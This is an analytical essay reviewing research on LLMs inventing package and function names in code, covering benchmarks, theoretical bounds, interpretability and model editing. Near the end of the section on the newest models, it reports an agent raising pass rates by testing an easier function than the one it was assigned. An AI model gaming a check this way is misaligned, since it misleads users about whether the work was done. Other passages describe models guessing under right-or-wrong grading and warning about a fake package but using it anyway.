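These rates are easy to confuse with the claim in the study's abstract that models use nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses. The 8.1% matches a figure for GPT-4 on DS-1000, but that figure is a share of GPT-4's errors, and most of its answers had no error.

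For the three larger models in the study (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3), the detailed results give only shares of errors. On BigCodeBench, these can be converted to shares of all answers. For example, 20.4% of GPT-4's answers failed to run and 36.6% of its errors were of the four types, so about 7.5% of all its answers had such an error. The same calculation gives 6.3% for Claude 3 and 8.0% for GPT-3.5. It is probably sound on this benchmark, because it also reproduces the published rates for the three small models. On ODEX, it gives rates that are far too high for the small models, so it can't be used for the larger ones.

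All these rates probably overstate how often the models invented something. The researchers checked 200 apparent hallucinations from each benchmark by hand and found that unclear tasks had caused 36.9% of them in ODEX and 34.1% in BigCodeBench. Their example of a missing module, `numpy_indexed`, is a real package on PyPI that was presumably not installed on the test machine.

In DS-1000, where the tasks are clearer, 57.1% of the cases were due to the flow of data or control through the program. For instance, averaging one column of a table gives a different type of object from averaging two, and code written for one type can fail on the other. Only 14.7% were due to how the library defines its functions. Many of these "hallucinations" therefore look more like errors in tracking an object than invented functions.

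On the other hand, the count misses any invention that raises no error or sits on a line that the tests never reach.

### Tests for real projects

Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026), in *XREPOTEST*, used newer models and a harder task. They asked models to write unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a function works, for 3,642 functions from real projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. In the basic setting the model was given little more than the function itself, and in another it was also given the whole file containing the function.

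They sorted the failures of three models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and the open GPT-OSS 120B) by cause. In Go, with the extra context, invented libraries fell from 23.2% to 3.9% of the API-hallucination failures, while invented functions rose from 71.2% to 85.9%. Because these are shares of the failures, the rise doesn't by itself show that the models invented more functions.

But these are shares of failures, and shares of a total always add up to 100%. If one cause becomes rarer, the share of the others goes up even when they happen no more often than before. API hallucinations as a whole fell from 18.9% to 14.4% of all Go tests. Multiplying the shares by these totals gives approximate failure rates, assuming that both sets of figures pool the same answers:

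| Invention in Go | Share of API failures, without the file (%) | With the file (%) | Share of all tests, without the file (%) | With the file (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 23.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Function | 71.2 | 85.9 | 13.4 | 12.3 |
| Wrong arguments | 5.5 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Context nearly eliminated invented libraries and hardly changed the rate of invented functions. The same calculation for the other languages also shows only small changes in invented functions, except in Julia, where they became more common:

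| Language | Tests that failed on an invented function, without the file (%) | With the file (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Julia | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Go | 13.4 | 12.3 |
| Ruby | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| Rust | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The averages may hide improvement in the better models. When the models were shown the file, the share of Go tests with any kind of API hallucination fell from 21.5% to 11.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 19.1% to 12.3% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 16.0% to 19.1% for GPT-OSS.

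Le Quang and colleagues suggest that a model learns from the file which packages to import, then makes up plausible methods for real types. In one of their examples, from the setting without the file, the mistake seems fairly innocent. A function returns a result with a field called `occurrences`, and GPT-5.2 wrote a test that reads `Occurrences`. In Go, a capital first letter marks a field as public, and this one was private. The model couldn't see the definition, and a programmer who couldn't open the file would also have had to guess. These rates therefore measure what models do when they must write code for something they can't look up, which is a different test from recalling a popular library.

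The study does little to isolate the effect of library versions. Its "other" category, which mostly holds outdated functions, makes up at most 1.1% of the API failures in any language. That may undercount outdated functions, since calling a function that a library has removed produces the same error as calling one that never existed.

### What is known about the newest models

The most recent models with natural rates in this section are GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were measured writing tests in a single attempt without tools. None of the studies here tested the strongest models of late 2026, so neither 12% nor 13% can be taken as the current rate.

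DELULU includes slightly newer models, but it measures whether they can tell real code from code containing an invented name. Erfanian and colleagues took real code, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 replace one correct name with a plausible false one, and kept 1,951 pairs in which the original runs and the altered version fails. They then asked models to review both versions, one at a time. A model got credit for a pair only if it accepted the real code and rejected the altered code, so guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time.

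| Reviewer | Imports (%) | Methods (%) | Parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.7 | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9 | 84.2 | 79.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 80.3 | 78.4 | 88.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 83.4 | 94.6 | 91.1 |

The better reviewers recognize most false methods and parameters, which is evidence against the claim that LLMs have no knowledge of what exists. Their scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary code, because the researchers kept only pairs that had already given a panel of other models trouble. Three of the four models on that panel came from OpenAI, which may also disadvantage GPT-5.4 relative to the Claude models.

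In the same benchmark's second part, 11 older open models filled in the missing code themselves. Only 0.7% to 2.0% of their completions were closer to the planted false version than to the real one. These figures don't measure how often models naturally invent names either, because a completion with a different false name could still be closer to the real code.

The single-attempt rates matter less if models stop inventing functions once they can look things up. Le Quang and colleagues tried this on a smaller sample with Claude Code, an agent that could read the whole project, run the tests it wrote and correct them. In Go, the share of tests that passed rose from 42.6% to 98.4%. Go's compiler rejects any call to a function that doesn't exist, so at most 1.6% of the finished tests could still have contained one. In PHP, more tests passed too, but often because the agent tested an easier function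 than the one it was given. The share of its tests that called the right function fell from 98.9% to 27.6%.

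## Why does a model invent a name instead of saying that it does not know?

A programmer who can't think of a suitable package usually says so or searches for one, but a model often writes an invented name. P2 is the premise that invented names show that the model lacks something. How strongly this behavior supports P2 depends on whether the model has any internal signal that it is guessing.

### Names that look right

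Package names often follow patterns, such as `py` before a subject or `utils` after it in Python. Training a model to predict text rewards it for learning these patterns, because they help it predict real names that it has rarely or never seen. For instance, a model that had never seen `pypdf` would predict it better if it had learned that `py` plus a subject is common. But a model that has learned this pattern also gives a fairly high probability to names that nobody has registered.

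Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B. The request was for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting centre. The model listed some real packages, including `cffi` and `iris`, along with `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which are not on PyPI. Both look plausible. (The programming language R does have a package called `ecmwfr`, so that name may be a mix-up between languages.)

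*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) both argue that models invent things mainly because they learn to match the distribution of text. Models also write one token at a time, so one that has written `import py` has to finish the name somehow. The 2025 paper rejects this as the explanation because any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a product of next-token probabilities, so the order of writing makes no statistical difference. The 2023 paper makes the same point but allows that the order may matter for real networks, whose limited computation could lead them to begin a sentence that has no true ending.

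### Why recognising errors matters for avoiding them

Kalai and colleagues begin with a task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier decides whether a piece of text is valid or an error. Half of the test items are valid texts, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in real writing, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random.

Any language model can serve as the classifier. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The model accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. Let err_iiv be the share of test items it gets wrong, and err the probability that it produces an error when it generates text freely. Then:

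err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and how often those texts really occur.

The proof takes only a few steps:

- Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a fraction *a* of all the errors. Each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates them with a total probability of at least *a*.
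- Suppose it also wrongly rejects valid texts that make up a share *b* of real writing. The model must then give rejected texts a total probability of at least *b* − δ.
- Each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total. The rest goes to errors.
- Adding the two amounts gives err ≥ *a* + *b* − |V|/|E| − δ. Since valid texts and errors each make up half of the test, *a* + *b* equals 2 × err_iiv.

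So if a model misjudges 10% of the test items and the two corrections are small, at least about 20% of what it generates will be errors. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, which is surely true of package names. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real training data to raise the error rate further.

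The remaining condition is that δ is small. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Prediction training pushes a model towards a similar match between its probabilities and actual frequencies. If the model could predict better by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down, further training would make that change. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the size of the improvement still available from a small rescaling. They expect it to be small in a base model, which has had only prediction training.

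A model that always answered "I don't know", or only repeated its training text word for word, could avoid errors, but it would predict new text poorly.

The bound covers errors with different causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. DeepSeek-V3 failed because tokens obscure individual letters, not because it lacked a fact. Spelling the word out gets around this problem.

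### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no rule that a model could learn. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and why. Nobody could work out from other sentences whether it is true.

They combine this with a method, dating back to Alan Turing, for estimating how much is still unseen. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species that turned up only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the facts in future text will be new. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for facts that weren't in its training text. It has no way to distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of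 that probability goes to false statements.

For *n* training documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The bound assumes that the documents are independent, contain no falsehoods and state at most one such fact each. It also assumes "regularity", meaning that on average every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

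The factor of 300 can make the bound useless. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so for birthdays this correction alone is about 82 percentage points. The 2025 paper gives a stronger bound that also covers questions and "I don't know" answers. With 100 million training examples, of which 20% are birthdays that appear once, the corrections total only about two points, and a perfectly calibrated model would give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has roughly this error rate, so the bound can't be raised much.

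This theory does little to explain errors with the names of popular packages, which appear in thousands of scripts. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent the titles of published articles, since most titles appear in several places, and they suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. The theory better fits Jain and colleagues' test of cloud functions, in which GPT-4o failed far more often on rare functions than on common ones. But they counted functions with up to ten appearances as rare, so the theorem about single appearances doesn't apply directly.

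Sometimes no package does the job, and people seldom publish a page to say so. The training text therefore contains many requests for packages that were answered with a name, and probably few that were answered with "there isn't one".

Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, since training after the prediction stage can reduce it while making the model less calibrated. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes an intervention that reduces hallucination by deliberately making a model miscalibrated, concentrating probability on well-learned facts. The statistical argument therefore gives P4 little support, because P4 is about everything that anyone might do to an LLM, and the bound restricts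 only models that stay calibrated.

### Tests that reward guessing

Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know".

Suppose a model's best guess at a package name has a 30% chance of being right. Under plain grading, the guess earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better. It would still be better with a 1% chance. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs three points:

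0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8

Abstaining still earns 0, so it is now the better choice. If the model had an 80% chance of being right, a guess would earn 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and the model should answer.

With this penalty, answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a threshold *t* in their instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) They want the main tests that developers compete on to use this scoring. They think a separate hallucination test would do little while all the other tests kept rewarding guesses.

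"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for saying "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model tries to repair real software and is graded on whether the repair passes a set of tests.

The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards if the reward is 1 for passing and 0 otherwise. A script that fails because it imports `sheet_deduper` scores 0, as does a reply that declines to write the script. Such training should favour real names over invented ones when the model can produce a real one, but it doesn't discourage guessing when the model can't.

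This account of why models guess is plausible, but the evidence for it is a calculation and a survey of benchmarks. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for errors and one without, and compare how often they invent names. Developers also don't rely on right-or-wrong grading alone. Google's technical report on its Gemma 2 models mentions training data that encourages refusals in order to reduce hallucination.

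If the account is right, P2 is weaker than it looks. A student who bluffs in an exam may know that they are bluffing. The comparison holds for a model only if something inside it distinguishes a guess from a memory.

### Signs of recognition inside models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for such a signal in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break each list down into a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something people can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

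The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. Then they looked for features that were active on one group and not on the other.

Some features, mostly in the middle layers, worked for all four types of entity. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responds to "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". Another responds to the made-up "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine", and to the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

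To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed them while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown entities, and strengthened random features as a control. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the network's weights made refusals much rarer. The unmodified model declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature.

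These results call for caution because strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, and all the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments also used large changes, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point. Ferrando and colleagues add that this kind of recognition may be specific to recalling facts and needn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

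The features came from the base model but still controlled refusals in the chat version. So prediction training alone had produced features that distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones, and later training seems to have used them.

Anthropic researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and reported a similar mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, they found that the model declines unfamiliar questions by default, but that "known entity" circuits override this refusal, sometimes wrongly.

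A wrong override could explain a name like `sheet_deduper`. Its parts are familiar, which may be enough to switch off the refusal even though the whole name is new. This is a guess, because these experiments concerned people, films and the like, and a request for code may not trigger the same default refusal. The closest evidence for code comes from Erfanian and colleagues' benchmark, in which the better models rejected most false names when they reviewed code. This means that the models often have the relevant knowledge, though they may still produce false names when they write code.

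### A blurred boundary between real and invented packages

Liu and colleagues take the mix of real and invented packages in the ECMWF answer as a sign that the model doesn't simply lack knowledge of packages. They describe the fault as a blurred boundary between valid and invalid names. In July 2026 they published BOUND, a method meant to sharpen this boundary by changing a very small part of the network.

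They tested it on three open models of 6.7 to 8 billion parameters: DeepSeekCoder, Qwen3 and Llama-3.1. For each model, they collected requests for which more than half of five answers contained an invented package. They used 50 of these requests to edit the model and kept several hundred others for testing. BOUND then works in two stages:

1. It measures how strongly the model prefers the invented names to the real ones at the start of its answer, and finds the five weight matrices that affect this preference most.
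2. It adds small trainable adjustments to those matrices. The training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were.

The editing took 83 seconds on average and the adjustments came to about 731 kilobytes. These are the averages for the three models on requests that had played no part in the editing:

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
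|---|---|---|
| Answers with an invented package | 85.7 | 31.1 |
| Package names that were invented | 44.2 | 15.3 |
| Answers with at least one real package | 80.5 | 82.3 |

The "before" rates are so high because Liu and colleagues chose requests that reliably caused inventions, so they say nothing about everyday use.

Fifty examples can't have taught a model the right packages for hundreds of other tasks, so the improvement must come largely from something that was already in the network. This supports the idea of a blurred boundary. Another possible explanation is that the edited model recommends a few famous packages, such as `numpy` and `pandas`, for almost every request. It could score well that way because a package counts as real if it exists, whether or not it suits the task. Scores on HumanEval barely changed, but that test wouldn't reveal this because its short problems mostly need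 no outside packages. Checking whether the recommended packages fit the tasks would help to decide between the two explanations.

The gains were smaller in other kinds of answers. The share of invented names fell from 33.4% to 22.0% when the models wrote install commands, but only from 26.2% to 22.8% when they wrote whole programs. The edit therefore helped least with programs, which are what most users want.

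An edit can make a model invent fewer packages but also recommend fewer real ones. ROME, an older method designed to change single facts, reduced the share of Llama-3.1's answers with an invented package from 83.7% to 15.9% on the test requests, but only 1.5% of the edited model's answers still contained a real package. BOUND avoids this by rewarding real names. When the researchers removed that reward, the share of answers with a real package fell to 15%.

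BOUND moves probability from invented package names to real ones. It doesn't train a model to answer "I don't know", so the model would still give a name when no package can satisfy the request.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that hallucination is mathematically unavoidable, which would support P4. The proof assumes a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a "ground truth" function. Under the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

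Their proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor developed in the 19th century. List all the models in a given class, at every stage of training, and list all the questions. Then choose the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it could look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
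|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Chosen truth | no | no | yes |

Every model is now wrong at least once, and a slightly more complicated choice makes each one wrong on infinitely many questions. The argument applies to any model that a computer can run, regardless of its design or how much data it was trained on.

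The theorem proves that for every model there is some possible truth that the model gets wrong, but the proof chooses that truth after the models are fixed, specifically to make them fail. It doesn't follow that every model gets the truth about our world wrong, and package names are a counterexample. The names on PyPI at any given moment form a finite list, so a simple program that stores the list can correctly report whether any name is on it. That program would count as a "model" under the paper's definition.

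The theorem also covers every computable procedure, so if a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, the theorem applies to human experts too. A limit that applies equally to the best experts can't show that a system will never surpass them.

Xu and colleagues list some real tasks that today's models must fail at, such as writing out every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so as *n* grows, the task soon becomes too long for any model to finish in a reasonable time. But they acknowledge that their result doesn't explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computing power, and looking up a package name is among the easiest computing problems.

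They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions, but their argument applies again as soon as it answers something outside its training data. Kalai and colleagues reply that a useful system can answer only from what it has. Their example is a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program is very limited, but it never hallucinates, so a system that may abstain can in principle avoid hallucination.

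The other way to avoid inventing a name is to look it up. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to a model with outside knowledge, because such a model receives information about the truth that wasn't in its training examples. A coding assistant that checks the package registry has this kind of knowledge. Xu and colleagues call the use of outside knowledge potentially effective but leave open how well it works at scale.

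Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but argue, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, that it doesn't matter in practice. Even if there are infinitely many questions a model would get wrong, it can still almost never make a mistake, because those questions may hardly ever come up. For example, suppose someone picks the number 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. There are infinitely many numbers from 20 upwards, but the chance of picking one of them is less than one in a million.

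They then prove that for any ground truth, a suitable training method with enough correct data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. This undermines claims like the conclusion of *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That paper uses the same kind of proof as Xu and colleagues, which shows that a model will make infinitely many errors but not that errors will be common.

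However, the training method in the proof simply memorises every question and answer up to a certain length, and the data it needs grows exponentially with that length. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters using only lower-case letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better without further assumptions about language, and they offer the memoriser only as a device for the proof. They also assume that users ask the same kinds of questions, in the same proportions, as the training data contains. Their result therefore doesn't predict that hallucination rates will become tiny in practice. For P4, it implies that when a real model keeps inventing names, the cause lies in its data or its algorithms, which developers can change.

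## Do larger models invent fewer names?

The simplest change a developer can make is to train a model with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a network has learned. Read most narrowly, P4 is the claim that this will not help. Whether that is right depends on whether the model or the user introduces the false name. Within a model family, larger models invent false names at a lower rate, but they are not much better at objecting when a user asks for a package that doesn't exist.

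### When the model picks the name

The fairest comparisons of size stay within one family of models, whose members mostly share training data and methods. Djire and colleagues had three such pairs among the small models that they asked for lists of packages, in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Invented names, share of all names (%) | Invented names, average per request (%) | Invented names, total |
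|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 → 6.7 | 39.2 → 20.9 | 21.9 → 20.2 | 3,567 → 3,861 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 → 4 | 38.2 → 18.4 | 24.2 → 18.1 | 17,226 → 7,716 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 → 3 | 47.9 → 27.6 | 30.0 → 23.9 | 48,330 → 8,340 |

In each family, the larger model's share of invented names is 18 to 20 percentage points lower. The gap shrinks to about 6 points for Gemma and Qwen when the researchers calculate the share for each request and then average over the requests, so that a list of 50 names counts as much as a list of two. Much of the smaller models' higher share therefore comes from requests where they wrote very long lists with many invented names. The smaller Qwen model wrote 100,896 names in total, while the larger one wrote 30,201 for the same requests.

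The gap between the smaller and larger models almost disappears for DeepSeek, partly because of how replies are scored. A reply that names no packages counts as 0%, and the smaller DeepSeek model named only half as many packages as the larger one, so such replies probably make its rate of invented names look too low.

Model size predicts the rate of invented names less well across model families than within them. Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in the study, invented 29.7% of its names, while a Gemma model with half as many parameters invented 18.4%.

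### When the request is impossible

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan wrote 270 programming requests by hand that no correct program can satisfy as worded, or that contain some other trap. They fall into three families:

- Theoretical impossibilities break a proven limit or contradict themselves. One request is to count exactly how many different items a stream of data contains, using a fixed amount of memory however many items arrive.
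- Plausible nonexistent entities are packages, functions, compiler settings and the like that sound real but aren't. One request asks for `serde_ultra`, a Rust package that nobody has published.
- The rest are mainly misspelled package names, packages from the wrong language, and classic problems with a twist that makes the textbook answer wrong.

A model that refused everything would do very well on most of these, so the researchers added 91 solvable requests. They made these by changing as little as possible, for example by replacing a false package with a real one. Across all models, only one of the 1,547 answers to the solvable requests wrongly refused.

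Seventeen open models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, each answered every request once, which gave 6,137 answers. Claude Opus 4.6 judged each answer with the help of a note explaining why the request was impossible. An answer that warned the user about a package but still used it counted as a hallucination.

To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled 138 answers by hand, and the judge agreed with 94% of the labels. It found 42 of the 45 hallucinations and wrongly flagged five other answers. The researcher first labelled the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, but then re-examined every disagreement before settling the final labels, so 94% may be a little generous. Errors of that size are still too small to explain the main differences between the groups below, which show the percentage of answers with a hallucination:

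| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent entities | npm and Rust packages only | Misspellings and other traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84 | 88 | 100 | 34 |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49 | 71 | 90 | 10 |
| 80 billion and over (5 models) | 32 | 61 | 85 | 13 |

The larger models are much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities. Their advantage is far smaller for plausible false names, and smallest for npm and Rust packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, complied with all 22 requests for false npm and Rust packages.

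Dasu and colleagues consider OpenAI's two gpt-oss models the cleanest comparison, because they share a training recipe and differ mainly in size (about 20 and 120 billion parameters). Both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but about as often on plausible entities (80% against 79%).

But in a second pair from the same study, the larger model hallucinated less. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B hallucinated on 69% of the impossible requests, and the 32B model from the same family and year on 37%. The paper's text doesn't break these two rates down by type of request, so the improvement could be mostly on the theoretical ones. Either way, we can't generalize from the gpt-oss pair about the effect of size.

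#### The exception

MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, hallucinated on only 31% of the plausible entities and 50% of the npm and Rust packages, which greatly lowers the average for the large models. The other four large models average about 69% on plausible entities and 94% on npm and Rust packages, compared with 71% and 90% for the middle group. Nearly all of the large models' improvement over the middle group on plausible names therefore comes from MiniMax-M3.

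MiniMax-M3 reasons at great length before it answers, which may be why it does better. However, on 28 of the 361 requests, it used up its limit of 16,384 tokens without giving an answer. Eight of those requests were solvable. With a limit of 131,072 tokens, 23 of the 28 runs finished.

Reasoning alone doesn't produce this result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B also reasons before answering, but it hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, almost twice the rate of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model of the same size that doesn't reason first. Even MiniMax-M3 described a nonexistent npm package, `@secure-io/sanitize`, as a Microsoft library and explained how to install it.

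#### Warnings that change nothing

In 19% of the hallucinated answers, the model warned that the package might not exist, or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. This share was 29% for the three models that hallucinated least and 4% for the two oldest models. The judge and the human agreed on how to classify such behaviour only 67% of the time, so these figures are rough.

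They are still relevant to P2, the premise that inventions show that models lack something. A model that writes a correct warning has some sign of the problem but lacks the habit of acting on it. It seems that training could change this.

### Why the two trends differ

Djire and colleagues measured natural inventions, while most of Dasu and colleagues' requests plant a false name or claim. The studies also used different models, which could explain the difference by itself. However, Djire and colleagues planted false names in front of their own models too, by telling them to install and use packages that don't exist. This allows a comparison with the same six models (the planted figures pool the published counts for the four languages):

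| Family | Natural: invented share of names, smaller → larger model (%) | Planted: false share of names, smaller → larger model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 39.2 → 20.9 | 81.3 → 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 38.2 → 18.4 | 75.2 → 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 47.9 → 27.6 | 64.5 → 70.3 |

When requests contain planted names, the larger model does somewhat better in one model family, about the same in another and worse in the third. So the kind of request matters, and the choice of models can't be the whole explanation.

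The two tasks need different knowledge. To avoid inventing a package for reading PDF files, a model needs to remember one real package that does the job, and a larger memory makes that more likely. To reject a planted name, it has to infer that the package doesn't exist from the fact that it doesn't remember it. The more real packages it doesn't remember, the less reliable this inference is. For example, a model that remembered one million of the 4.2 million names on npm would wrongly reject any of the other 3.2 million if it reasoned this way.

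A user's request for a package by name is also evidence that the package exists, since people who ask for one have usually seen it somewhere. A human programmer would probably believe the user too, at least until the installation failed. Accepting a planted name is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than inventing one.

The results only partly fit the idea that models invent names solely because their memory is incomplete. If that were so, models should do best where the catalogue is small and well documented. The five largest models that Dasu and colleagues tested accepted as real 15% of the false Java functions and classes, 50% of the false PyPI packages and 87% of the false npm packages. But they also accepted 84% of the false Rust packages, although Rust's registry is much smaller than npm's.

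Models also hallucinate more often when a request looks less suspicious. Together, the 17 models accepted 14% of the misspelled package names but 94% of the correctly spelled fictional npm names. Requests worded as asking for an example for internal documentation led to hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests worded as coming from someone learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of that gap may come from differences between the requests themselves.

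### Can anyone extend these trends?

The rate of invented names can't keep falling at the same pace as models grow. DeepSeek-Coder's rate fell by 18.3 percentage points when its size grew about fivefold. If each further fivefold increase removed another 18.3 points, the rate would reach zero at about 44 billion parameters. But DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, still invented 4.8% of its package names in Churilov's 2026 test, although the two tests used different methods.

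When the rates are this low, other differences between models may matter more than size. In Churilov's test, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the gap was too large to attribute to chance.

The planted trend is even harder to extend. For plausible entities, the correlation between model size and hallucination rate is −0.47 (p = 0.059). If size had no effect, a correlation at least that strong would occur about 6% of the time. For theoretical impossibilities, the correlation is −0.71, and one at least that strong would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

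Even the clearer trend may not be due only to size. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so the largest models were also trained with newer methods. Gemma 4 31B, a model from 2026, hallucinated on 29% of the impossible requests, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 20 times as large and a year older, did so on 53%. The researchers also ran the 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form, with each parameter rounded to 4 bits, and ran the larger ones at full precision. If the rounding made the smaller models hallucinate more, it made the larger ones look better by comparison.

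All 17 models are open, so the study doesn't cover the strongest closed models. Together, the two studies suggest that greater size clearly reduces natural inventions among very small models. Above roughly 30 billion parameters, nobody seems to have separated the effect of size from that of training.

### What size does to knowledge of facts

Tests of general factual knowledge do include the strongest closed models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models without documents or tools and reports that accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, over a range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found the same kind of relationship in 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Llama models did better than their size predicts, and Gemma and Qwen models did worse.

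Both papers also studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and found that the models' knowledge was more closely related to their total number of parameters than to the number used per token. The larger gpt-oss model has over five times as many total parameters as the smaller one, so it should remember considerably more, but it was no better at rejecting plausible false names.

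#### Knowing more and guessing less

Knowing more facts doesn't necessarily stop a model from making up the ones it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured the two things separately. Their test has 6,000 difficult questions from six fields, one of which is software engineering. One of the paper's examples asks which version of NumPy first accepted an empty list for a certain parameter. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The test has two main measures:

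- net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions that the model did not get right

A wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns, so guessing pays only if the model has a better than even chance of being right. This is a mild version of the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. The published rates imply the following split of answers for three models of 2025:

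| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 |

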